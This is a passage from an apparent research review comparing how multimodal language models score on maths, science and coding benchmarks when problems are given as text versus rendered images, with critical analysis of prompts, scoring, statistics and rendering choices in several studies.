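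That last omission matters most for Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite. On GSM-Symbolic problems that it copied perfectly, it scored 79.4 percent from text and 50.5 percent from images, a far larger gap than any on MATH-500, where the prompt also asked for working. It may have skipped the working anyway, or its replies may have broken the required format, which counted as wrong. On SOEBENCH it scored higher from images (49.3 percent) than from text (42.7 percent), so a general weakness with images doesn't explain the gap well. Most models had much smaller gaps on GSM-Symbolic. Compared with their text scores, GPT-5-mini scored one point lower from images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.3 points lower, from a believable text score of 84.4 percent, and InternVL3-14B scored 1.8 points higher.

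Nine of the 15 models scored higher on SOEBENCH from text and six from images, and with 150 puzzles a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. These results don't support the general conclusion by Van Sprang and colleagues that models "inherently perform better through the text modality". The largest difference was in favour of images, with InternVL3-2B solving 33.3 percent of the puzzles from images and 14.0 percent from text.

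Asking the models to transcribe each image before solving the problem had mixed effects. It raised Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite's score on GSM-Symbolic by 9 points, less than a third of the gap between its text and image scores, and raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on SOEBENCH by 10 points. But InternVL3-2B's score on SOEBENCH fell from 33.3 to 9.3 percent.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

More accurate models agree with themselves more often even if nothing else connects their answers, because there is only one right answer to agree on. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, calculated this effect for questions with four options. If a model has accuracy p in both of two forms and its answers are otherwise unrelated, they match with probability

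p² + (1 − p)²/3

The first term covers two right answers and the second covers two identical wrong ones. The answers match 33 percent of the time at 50 percent accuracy and 81 percent of the time at 90 percent accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested 21 models on chess, chemistry, music and graph problems, presented both in text notation and as diagrams. For most models, agreement between the two forms was much closer to this baseline than to perfect agreement.

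The same calculation works for REST's three forms. With accuracies a, b and c, unrelated answers all match with probability abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)/9. On the MMLU questions that each model copied perfectly, this gives:

| Model | Accuracy: text, mixed, image | RER if answers were unrelated | Actual RER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Tiny | 29.5, 26.6, 25.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4 | 47.0, 44.2, 31.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
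| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6, 71.8, 72.9 | 38.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3, 86.5, 87.8 | 67.8 | 85.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and GPT-5-mini's answers agree across forms of the same question far more than the baseline predicts. This is expected because some questions are easy in any form, while the baseline treats all questions as equally hard. The results at the bottom of the table are surprising, since Phi-4's agreement is exactly at the baseline and Deepseek-Tiny's is below it.

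Deepseek-Tiny may often have repeated the sample reply that each prompt included to show the format. For MMLU, the sample answer was A in the text prompt, B in the mixed prompt and C in the image prompt. A model that always repeated the sample would have an RER of zero, but it would get about 75 percent of the questions right in one of the three forms. Pure guessing would give an RER of about 6 percent, with 58 percent of the questions right at least once. Deepseek-Tiny had an RER of 2.3 percent and got 68.7 percent right at least once, which is closer to repeating the sample than to guessing. Van Sprang and colleagues also found it repeating the sample when they asked it to copy out the SOEBENCH puzzles.

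Phi-4 may also have been repeating an answer letter part of the time. On GSM-Symbolic, which has no answer letters, it solved 36.7 percent of the problems in all three forms, compared with the 23 percent expected if its successes in each form were unrelated. Counting how often each model chose each letter in each form would show whether the models were repeating letters. Without that count, an RER of 6.6 or 14.9 is weak evidence that these models handle images and text differently.

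### The missing comparison between two typed versions

Some disagreement would probably appear even without images. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models reworded versions of typed questions, after checking that the meaning had not changed. They used deterministic decoding, so random word choice could not cause the differences. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across wordings on 12.7 percent of questions, although using the most common answer changed its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The highest rate for any model and benchmark was above 23 percent.

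REST asks models to solve "the following question" when the problem is typed and "the question in the image" when it is shown as an image. It has no second typed version for comparison, so its RER includes any disagreement caused by the change in instruction. This disagreement is probably smaller than what Faghih and colleagues found, because the questions themselves keep their wording. Giving models the same typed question with two different instructions would measure the effect.

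The models' ranking may be more reliable than their exact scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. The accuracy of the 34 models they tested fell, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable.

### Resolution, visual tokens, fonts and colours

A second benchmark, REST+, contains 1,085 MMLU questions, each rendered as ten images. Nine of the images combine three typefaces with resolutions of 50, 100 and 200 DPI, and the tenth is in colour. RER is lower on REST+ than on REST partly because more answers have to match. GPT-5-mini's RER falls from 85.8 percent on the MMLU questions in REST to 67.6 percent on REST+.

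Misreading matters much more at low resolution. When resolution dropped from 200 to 50 DPI, the share of images Claude Haiku 4.5 copied perfectly fell from 94.3 to 57.4 percent, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 73.4 percent. On images it copied perfectly, accuracy fell only from 83.6 to 82.1 percent. Restricting REST+ to perfectly copied images raises Haiku's RER from 45.8 to 65.7 percent and moves it from ninth place to fourth. GPT-5-mini still lost 3.5 points at 50 DPI on images it could copy, so legibility may not be the only reason resolution matters.

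In some models, higher resolution also means more visual tokens. Qwen2.5-VL used an average of 106 visual tokens at 50 DPI and 978 at 200 DPI, compared with 142 tokens for the typed question. Over that range, the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 67.3 to 71.9 percent, while the 32-billion version stayed at about 82 percent. The 32-billion version scored slightly higher on the 50 DPI images than on text, even though the images used fewer tokens. Because sharpness and token count rise together in Qwen2.5-VL, it is unclear from its scores which of them helps. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every resolution and had the highest RER on REST+.

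Typeface usually changed scores by less than 2 points, although other experiments have found larger effects. Haiku scored 76.3 percent with Courier New and 82.7 percent with DejaVu Sans, but the difference shrank to about a point on images it copied perfectly.

The finding on colour is much less secure. Van Sprang and colleagues report that coloured text, especially red or yellow, makes most models more accurate. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so the score for red comes from about 181 questions, while *Same Content, Different Answers* compares it with the score for black text on all 1,085. If the red questions happened to be easier, most models would appear to read red better. Harder questions could likewise explain why most models scored lower on blue than on black. Every model scored higher on at least one colour than on black, but the best of six colour scores would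 often beat the black score by luck, since each has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing coloured and black versions of the same questions would remove the differences in difficulty.

### Do consistent models represent words and images alike?

Van Sprang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the open models. They took 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, along with each photograph's label as typed text and as an image of the written word. For each input, they averaged the model's internal vectors into one. They checked how often an image's vector was closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other label's, and kept the best result from any layer. Models that matched images to labels more often also tended to have higher RERs.

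The paper calls this a possible mechanism, but better models might simply be better at both tasks. Cho and Park (2026) give another reason for caution in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*. In three models that accept both sound and images, they found a pattern in the internal vectors that predicted when the two inputs would lead to different answers. Shifting the vectors along that pattern changed the answers no more than a random shift did. Shifting the part that encoded the answer, for one input only, made previously matching answers disagree in 77 to 100 percent of cases. So a feature can predict disagreement without causing it, and this may be true of the similarity that van Sprang and colleagues measured. To test this directly, they propose training a model so that its vectors for text and images become more alike and checking whether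 its RER rises.

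## Science questions and code: smaller and less regular gaps

On multiple-choice science and knowledge questions, the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested on GSM8K usually scored about as well from images as from text. The models' results on code were more erratic, and several wrote correct programs more often from images than from text. The prompts and the scoring cause part of this irregularity, as they did with arithmetic.

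### Scores on MMLU, ARC and GPQA

Every question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. In the image columns below, the picture contains both the question and the format instruction:

| Model | MMLU text | MMLU image | ARC text | ARC image | GPQA text | GPQA image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.33 | 90.93 | 96.25 | 95.48 | 81.25 | 80.13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.83 | 33.93 | 92.24 | 90.27 | 33.71 | 32.81 |
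| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.97 | 62.27 | 92.66 | 92.66 | 42.63 | 34.60 |
| Pixtral-12B | 37.89 | 42.76 | 84.64 | 61.77 | 31.25 | 27.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.80 | 67.36 | 87.20 | 89.42 | 34.15 | 30.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.34 | 73.79 | 93.09 | 90.02 | 42.41 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.44 | 71.01 | 91.72 | 91.04 | 43.75 | 35.04 |

In 16 of the 21 comparisons, the text and image scores are within 5 points. GPT-5.2's text score on ARC is 97.70 in the main results but 96.25 in the full results. The higher number is also its one-pass transcription score, so it may be a copying error. The gap between text and image is 2.2 points using 97.70 and 0.8 using 96.25.

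The largest gap is InternVL3-8B's 26 points on MMLU. The model's score rose from 33.93 to 69.09 percent when the format instruction was typed and only the question stayed in the image, so misreading can't explain the gap. The typed-instruction score is also 9 points above the text score, so the original image and text scores probably both understate the model's ability to answer the questions.

Pixtral-12B's drop of 23 points on ARC is harder to dismiss, since its text score there is believable. Typing the instruction recovers 9 of the 23 points. The remaining conditions give a less orderly picture:

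| Model | MMLU, typed instruction | MMLU, transcribe-then-solve | ARC, typed instruction | ARC, transcribe-then-solve | GPQA, typed instruction | GPQA, transcribe-then-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.06 | 86.72 | 92.24 | 97.18 | 81.25 | 80.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.09 | 71.86 | 91.30 | 70.73 | 32.14 | 33.26 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.70 | 80.75 | 92.41 | 71.93 | 40.40 | 46.21 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.60 | 44.25 | 71.25 | 38.74 | 30.36 | 30.36 |
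| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.97 | 67.08 | 85.92 | 66.55 | 34.15 | 32.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75.47 | 80.38 | 91.30 | 94.37 | 41.52 | 43.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.29 | 73.61 | 91.38 | 71.50 | 39.29 | 36.38 |

On ARC, five models lose 20 points or more when they work from their own transcripts. Four of the five can read the images, since they score about 90 percent when answering directly from them, even though the usual subtraction would count the drop as a large reading loss. With transcripts, those four all score between 66 and 72 percent, which is more likely to reflect a shared fault in the second pass or in the scoring than four models that happen to copy equally badly. A scoring problem is clearer in one-pass transcription. With that prompt, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored 0.00 on ARC and below 1 percent on MMLU, where guessing at random would score 25 percent.

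### Which GPQA questions?

The models almost certainly answered a 448-question version of GPQA, so their scores shouldn't be compared with GPQA Diamond scores from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues say that they used Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answer correctly and non-experts often miss. But no whole number of right answers out of 198 gives GPT-5.2's text score of 81.25 percent, since 160 gives 80.81 and 161 gives 81.31. With 448 questions, 364 right answers give exactly 81.25, and the appendix describes GPQA as a set of 448.

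With 448 questions, a score near 40 percent has a standard error of 2.3 points. The drops of 8 to 9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B are probably real, but most of the others could be due to chance. The weaker models' scores also have little room to fall. Pixtral-12B scores 31 percent from text, only 6 points above guessing, so even a severe problem with images could lower its score only slightly.

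### Why skipped working costs less on recall questions

One sample question asks for the best evidence that rocks on the Moon's surface are mostly older than those on Earth's. The answer is radioactive dating of lunar samples, and a model that has learned this can give the letter immediately. The dance-class problem from GSM8K needs four intermediate numbers, each depending on the one before. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. If it answers immediately, it must do all the work before writing the first token.

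Errors also accumulate over steps. If a model that doesn't write out its working gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will answer 90 percent of one-step questions correctly, but only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of five-step problems. Multiple choice reduces the loss further, because a model that has made an error will still guess the right letter a quarter of the time, whereas a wrong number in GSM8K gets no credit.

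Qwen3-VL-8B's results fit this account well. Its gap is 63 points on GSM8K, 7 points on MMLU (which includes some mathematics), and less than 1 point on ARC.

Differences between the prompts could also explain the smaller gaps, though. On MMLU and ARC, the typed version starts with an instruction to respond with just the letter of the correct answer, and the picture omits it. That instruction may have kept the model from writing out its working in text mode too, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The typed GPQA prompt has no such instruction, and Qwen3-VL-8B's gap there is 9 points, although GPQA is also harder. Rerunning the tests with identical wording would separate the two explanations. Comparing the gaps on MMLU's mathematics and history questions would also help, since both use the same prompt.

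### Do harder questions widen the gap?

In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) tested nine older models on multiple-choice questions, with the question given as text and the answer options as an image. The average loss was 2.5 percent on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU. It was 7.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with a focus on science and mathematics, and 7.4 percent on GPQA Diamond. Clavié and Brand conclude that difficulty increases the loss.

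The trend is plausible but has other possible causes. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options instead of four, so more of the text is in the picture. The losses also appear to be percentages of the text score, so a 4-point drop is a 5 percent loss from a score of 80 but a 10 percent loss from a score of 40. The samples were also small, with at most 35 questions from each subset of a benchmark, which may be why GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3 and 5 percent higher on GPQA with pictures.

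The study's results suggest that few of the pictures were simply hard to read, because most models should fail on the same ones if they were. Only 3.1 percent of the questions changed between right and wrong for more than five of the nine models, and most of the questions that changed did so for just one or two.

The newer models that Lau and colleagues tested also had wider gaps on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, with a typed instruction to reason step by step, they scored:

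| Model | Text | Image | Text–image gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 76.1 | 66.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |

The same models lost only 2 to 3 points on MATH-500. Each score on the 198 science questions is a mean of three runs but still has a standard error of about 3 points. Gemini-3.6-Flash's gap is equal to 8 questions and could be chance. Gemma4-31B's gap is equal to 20 questions, which is much less likely to be chance.

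Lau and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens for all models and datasets, which may have affected these results. The limit can't have cut off many text-mode replies on MATH-500, because all three models scored about 96 percent or more. Graduate-level science questions may need longer solutions, in which case the limit would lower scores in both modes.

The limit on reply length could also widen the gap. The general-purpose models that Ge tested wrote at least 1.5 times as much when they read long documents as images rather than as text. At that ratio, a solution that takes 1,500 tokens from text would take 2,250 from an image and be cut off. It is unknown whether short science questions shown as images also lengthen replies, because the published reply lengths cover only MATH-500 and four small models. Text scores far below those that the developers publish for the same models would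 suggest that replies were cut off, and a rerun with a much higher limit would show whether they were.

### HumanEval: 164 short programs

HumanEval gives a function's name and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function in Python, and it passes if it survives a set of hidden tests. Sun and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem:

| Model | Text | Image, instruction inside | Image, typed instruction | One-pass transcription | Transcribe-then-solve |
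|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 71.34 | 98.17 | 100.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.24 | 89.02 | 90.24 | 84.76 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.22 | 82.93 | 82.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.51 | 85.98 | 22.56 | 0.00 | 82.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.15 | 65.24 | 83.54 | 0.00 | 64.02 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.71 | 45.12 | 71.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral-12B | 39.02 | 47.56 | 79.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

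When the whole problem is shown as an image, four models score higher than they do on text, GPT-5.2 scores the same, and the two InternVL models score lower. InternVL3.5-8B solves two fewer problems from the image than from text.

Most of these differences are too small to trust. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 125 of the 164 problems from text, or 76.22 percent, and the standard error of that score is

√(0.7622 × 0.2378 / 164) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

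The model's score on images has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the image and text results are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the model's 6.7-point advantage on images has a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 15. By the same calculation, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 16-point advantage is clearly beyond chance, and InternVL3-8B's 12-point loss is borderline.

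Averaging many attempts per problem would reduce the effect of chance on the scores. On a single attempt, a function that a model gets right half the time counts as a full success or a full failure, so two runs in the *same* mode can differ by several problems. Because both modes use the same 164 problems, differences in difficulty between problems matter less for the comparison.

Scores changed more when Sun and colleagues moved the instruction from the picture to typed text. GPT-5.2 went from solving every problem to failing 47, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 63 points. Both models also did worse with a typed instruction on GSM8K, so an awkward prompt may also explain the drops here. Pixtral-12B improved from 78 solved problems to 130, about twice the 64 it solved from text, so its text score understates its ability. The four apparent advantages for images may therefore partly reflect which prompt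 produced code that the scoring program could run.

### Can lost indentation explain the zeros?

Three models scored zero on HumanEval when they worked from their own transcripts. Sun and colleagues suggest that copying strips out indentation and spacing. In Python this can be fatal, because indentation determines which lines belong together:

```
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
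        total = total + n
    return total
```

Given 3, 4 and 5, this function returns 12. If a transcript indents the last line by four more spaces, the line becomes part of the loop, and the function returns 3 after the first number. If the transcript drops all the indentation, Python can't run the code.

A HumanEval picture shows only the function's name, its description and usually some sample results, so the model writes the indented body itself. Lost spaces might occasionally confuse it, but they are unlikely to make it fail all 164 problems, especially when Qwen3-VL-8B solved 136 of them directly from the pictures. As with the zeros on ARC, it is more likely that the scoring program couldn't use the form of the replies. Indentation should matter more in tasks where the picture contains a complete program.

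### Longer code as images

In *Seeing Is Coding*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such tasks, five times each. They showed the code as black-on-white images, gave the instruction as text, and scaled the images to use as many visual tokens as the code used text tokens. One task had 200 multiple-choice questions about Python code. GPT-5.1 had scored 81.5 percent on an existing set of this kind without seeing the code, so they built a new set from 35 repositories created after August 2025. Three programmers had to approve every question.

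| Model | Without the code | Code as text | Code as image | Text–image gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL (235B) | 45.6 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 25.9 |
| GLM-4.6v | 37.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.3 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.7 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40.2 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | −2.4 |

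The first column shows how much the models can guess, and some of the losses look worse when compared with it. Typed code raises Qwen-3-VL's score by 38 points, but an image of the same code raises it by only 12. This model has 235 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as Qwen3-VL-8B. The two Gemini 3 models lose nothing with images and score slightly higher. Shi and colleagues report these advantages as statistically significant, but they amount to 3 and 5 questions out of 200, and repeating the same questions five times gives little evidence of how the models would do on new ones.

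In the code completion task, one model did worse with context given as images than with no context at all. The models had to continue code given as text, with related code from the same project as context. Qwen-3-VL's output was 49.7 percent similar to the correct line when the context was text, 45.0 percent with no context, and 35.5 percent when the context was images. A model that couldn't read the images should have done about as well as with no context. When Shi and colleagues shrank the images to an eighth of the tokens, similarity rose to 41.1 percent, and they suggest that the blurred images interfered less. With full-size images, the other models didn't fall below their no-context scores in this test.

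Images sometimes helped models spot clones, which are pairs of short functions that do the same thing in different ways. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.4 percent with text to 64.8 percent with images. Shi and colleagues describe this as a 42 percent improvement in F1, a score that reflects both missed clones and false alarms. The published scores imply that the model found about 20 of the 100 true clones from text and 31 from images, with one or two false alarms each time, which is a real gain from a very low starting point. GLM-4.6v, the most accurate model on this task from text, fell from 81.6 percent to 69.6 percent with images.

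Misreading is a more plausible cause of the gap for code than for word problems. When the seven models copied out 100 fresh code samples, most made some errors even at full size, such as dropping punctuation or confusing characters that look alike. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, point out that a single missing operator can make code invalid. They found images better suited to tasks that need a broad view of a program than to those that need exact symbols. The Gemini 3 models copied best and also had no gap on the code questions, which fits this explanation. But Shi and colleagues didn't have the models answer from their own transcripts, so their results can't separate reading loss from residual loss. Their categories of copying error also ignore white space, so they would miss a lost indent.

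Coding agents, which search a project, edit files and run tests, may be less affected by images. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?*, gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, and turned the source code that the agents opened into images. The agents repaired about as many bugs as they did with code given as text, although results became unstable when the images were heavily compressed. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points, so a modest loss could go unnoticed. Search results and test output remained text, so an agent that misreads a variable name will often get a readable error message and can correct the mistake before it submits the repair.

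## Fonts, resolution and real documents

Most of the results so far come from images of clean print on a plain background. Changing the font or the size of such an image can move a model's score by many points. Sun and colleagues also argue that the text–image gap is partly an artefact of these images, which don't look like the documents models see in training. The idea is plausible, but their main evidence, a test on scientific papers, has serious problems.

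### How many visual tokens does a line of text get?

The number depends on the size of the image, the size of the patches, and how many patches the model merges into one visual token. In Qwen2.5-VL, where four merged patches cover 28 by 28 pixels, a 1280 by 720 image becomes 1288 by 728 after resizing, which gives

(1288 / 28) × (728 / 28) = 46 × 26 = 1,196 visual tokens

Suppose a line of 40 characters on this image is 560 pixels wide and 28 pixels high, and lines up with the grid. It gets 560 / 28 = 20 visual tokens, one for every two characters. The same line as typed text would take about ten tokens.

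Halving the height and width of the image leaves 23 × 13 = 299 visual tokens, a quarter as many. The line is now 280 by 14 pixels, so it crosses only ten blocks and shares them with a neighbouring line. Each token has to represent about eight characters instead of two.

Stronger compression also lowers the token count. If the model merged 16 patches into each token instead of four, the full-size image would also become 299 tokens. But the vision encoder would still receive the letters at full size, whereas shrinking the image blurs them before they reach the encoder.

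### Smaller images and smaller letters

Sun and colleagues shrank their images of ARC and HumanEval questions in steps. Most models kept their accuracy until the images fell below half the original resolution, then lost it quickly. InternVL3.5-8B was barely affected at any size. They credit its Visual Resolution Router, which adjusts how strongly the model compresses an image, but report no test without it. Another possible reason is that the model's token count stayed steady as the images shrank. This happened with the related InternVL3-14B in tests by van Sprang and colleagues, where smaller images were less sharp but got no fewer tokens.

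In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied the letter size instead, on images 800 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both scored lowest with 9-point letters and highest with letters of 32 to 48 points, but even at the best size they scored lower than on typed text. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the score gap between typed text and images was 7.7 points with 9-point letters and almost zero with large ones.

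Sun and colleagues, however, got better results from a compact 10-point rendering than from larger images. The two findings may not conflict, because the size of 10-point text in pixels depends on the resolution. It is 10 pixels at 72 dots per inch and about 42 pixels at 300.

### Handwriting and ordinary fonts

Sun and colleagues also drew their problems in four styles: the usual Noto Sans Math, the same font with inverted colours, the fixed-width DejaVu Sans Mono, and Priestacy, which imitates handwriting. The style changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most. Van Sprang and colleagues had compared DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font and found no clear effect.

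The disagreement can't be explained by what each group measured, as Sun and colleagues propose. They measured accuracy, while van Sprang and colleagues measured whether a model's answers agree across versions of a question. But van Sprang and colleagues also published accuracy for each font, and it hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.0, 67.2 and 69.7 percent in the three fonts. Agreement varied more, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5, which has trouble reading Courier New. Its answers to all versions of a question matched on 74.7 percent of questions in DejaVu Sans and only 54.9 percent in Courier New.

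A difference between the fonts themselves is more likely. Liu and colleagues found little difference between Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria, but Brush Script, a font that looks handwritten, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLU from 68.5 to 64.5 percent. It also widened GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's gap to 9.2 points, compared with 3.1 on the benchmark as a whole.

Those losses are still far below 47 points, but 47 is the largest change for any pairing of model and benchmark, so a typical change is smaller. Priestacy may also be harder to read than Brush Script, or the font may have changed how the model replied. On GSM8K, moving the instruction out of the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score by 90 points without making the problem any harder to read, and an odd font could similarly lead a model to answer without showing its reasoning. Van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning,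 which would make such a switch less likely. Transcripts and reply lengths for the handwritten images would help to distinguish these explanations.

According to Sun and colleagues, inverted and fixed-width print do little harm because they are common in training data, while handwriting is rare. They did not measure how common any of these styles is, and handwriting is also harder to read. An unusual but clear printed typeface would better test the effect of familiarity.

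### Long texts as images, to save tokens

Some researchers turn text into images because an image can hold a long text in fewer tokens. Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, hid a number in a long passage, gave the passage to a model as an image, and asked for the number. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found the number in a passage of 2,369 text tokens 98 percent of the time when the image took 998 visual tokens, compared with 100 percent from typed text. Across the image sizes they tried, this model and GPT-4.1-mini needed roughly 40 to 60 percent fewer tokens than with typed text and scored 97 to 99 percent.

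The high accuracy follows partly from how Li and colleagues chose the passages. They lengthened the text until accuracy fell more than three points below the score for typed text, and reported the longest passage before that drop. Beyond this limit, accuracy fell steeply. Whether images saved time depended on the model. The largest images cut Qwen2.5-VL-72B's time per question from 5.09 to 3.35 seconds, but GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 0.58 to 1.95 seconds.

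They also had the models summarise news articles. Using images cut GPT-4.1-mini's input from 693 tokens to 225 and lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, from 16.26 to 15.31. Two methods that delete less important words from the text did worse, at 12.79 and 13.75.

Finding a number or summarising an article doesn't require arithmetic, and a summary can still be accurate if a few words are misread. Li and colleagues leave mathematics to future work, noting that most words in a mathematical prompt matter. GSM8K's short word problems are also far from the limit they found. Sun and colleagues estimate that processing a GSM8K problem as an image takes 1.6 to 13.7 times as much computation as processing it as text, depending on the model. Much of the computation for the image is used on blank canvas, but a shortage of visual tokens probably doesn't cause the gap on GSM8K,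 especially for models that can transcribe the problem from the same image.

### Two broader benchmarks

*PixelWorld* covers a wider range of material than most of these tests. Lyu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *PixelWorld*, converted existing benchmarks into images and tested five older models, the largest of them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their images were 256 pixels high and 512 to 1,024 wide, with artificial noise to imitate a camera. The losses therefore include any damage from the noise. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the changes were:

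| Benchmark | Task | Change from text to image, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Understanding sentences | −3.9 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | −6.5 |
| TableBench | Questions about tables | −4.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | −15.5 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | −16.8 |
| SlidesVQA | Questions about slides | +34.2 |

The prompts for MMLU-Pro and MBPP asked for step-by-step reasoning, but this alone did not prevent large losses. Lyu and colleagues conclude that larger models handle images better. On ARC, GPT-4o lost 0.6 points and Qwen2-VL-2B lost 21.7. But GPT-4o lost more than 25 points on MMLU-Pro, so it did not handle images well there.

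The model did better on slides shown as images because the text version is an OCR copy of the real slides without their layout, so the model had less information in text mode. The same problem affects the scientific papers discussed below.

*VISTA-Bench* uses newer models and cleaner images. Its 1,500 questions, mostly multiple choice, come from four existing benchmarks. A thousand of them are about a picture, which the model always sees, and only the question changes between typed and rendered text. The other 500 are knowledge questions from MMLU with no picture, so they are the closest match to the tests in earlier sections. Liu and colleagues tested about 30 models, including these:

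| Model | All questions: text | All questions: image | No picture: text | No picture: image | Gap, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3 | 50.2 | 71.2 | 57.6 | 13.6 |
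| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1 | 52.3 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.3 | 51.7 | 62.0 | 62.4 | −0.4 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 69.2 | 28.6 | 40.6 |

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap, since the gap here is larger for the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 than for the 8-billion one. A model with a small gap in one study can also have a large gap in another. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on MMLU and InternVL3.5-8B lost 1.7, but on this selection of MMLU questions they lose 13.0 and 13.6. With 500 questions, a difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the discrepancy. Differences in the prompts, settings, rendering and choice of questions probably do. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no gap on MMLU in either study.

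Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to difficulty in reading the images. To test this, they transcribed the images with a separate program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, and gave the models the transcripts. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 56.0 percent, which splits its gap of nearly 7 points into a reading loss of 3.1 (from original text to transcripts) and a residual loss of 3.7 (from transcripts to images). For InternVL3.5-8B, the losses were 2.4 and 6.7 points. Good OCR therefore removes more than half of each gap. But as in the VisTIRA experiment, the tested models didn't make the transcripts themselves, so the residual loss may include some misreading. The results are about equally consistent with a reading problem and a reasoning problem.

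### Scientific papers

Sun and colleagues wanted images that models would meet outside a benchmark. For QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, they converted the original PDF pages into images. For SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, they took screenshots of the articles. GPT-5 marked each answer as right, half right or wrong. In the image columns, the question and instruction are inside the picture too:

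| Model | QASPER text | QASPER image | SQuAD text | SQuAD image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.92 | 77.25 | 97.50 | 71.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.27 | 70.75 | 95.00 | 85.50 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.38 | 61.07 | 98.00 | 86.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.02 | 54.43 | 82.50 | 76.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.49 | 64.38 | 80.00 | 83.50 |
| Pixtral-12B | – | – | 91.50 | 83.50 |

On QASPER, every model scores 10 to 34 points higher with images than with text. Sun and colleagues attribute this to real PDF pages being similar to the documents in the models' training data.

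They say they removed all questions that depend on tables or figures, because the typed papers don't contain them. Yet the scores of GPT-5.2 (called GPT-5 in the appendix), InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are identical to scores in the appendix that a note describes as being for the questions that do depend on tables or figures. If the note is right, the comparison used only questions for which the typed paper lacks something the model needs. Models would then score higher on images because the images contain more information, regardless of how they look.

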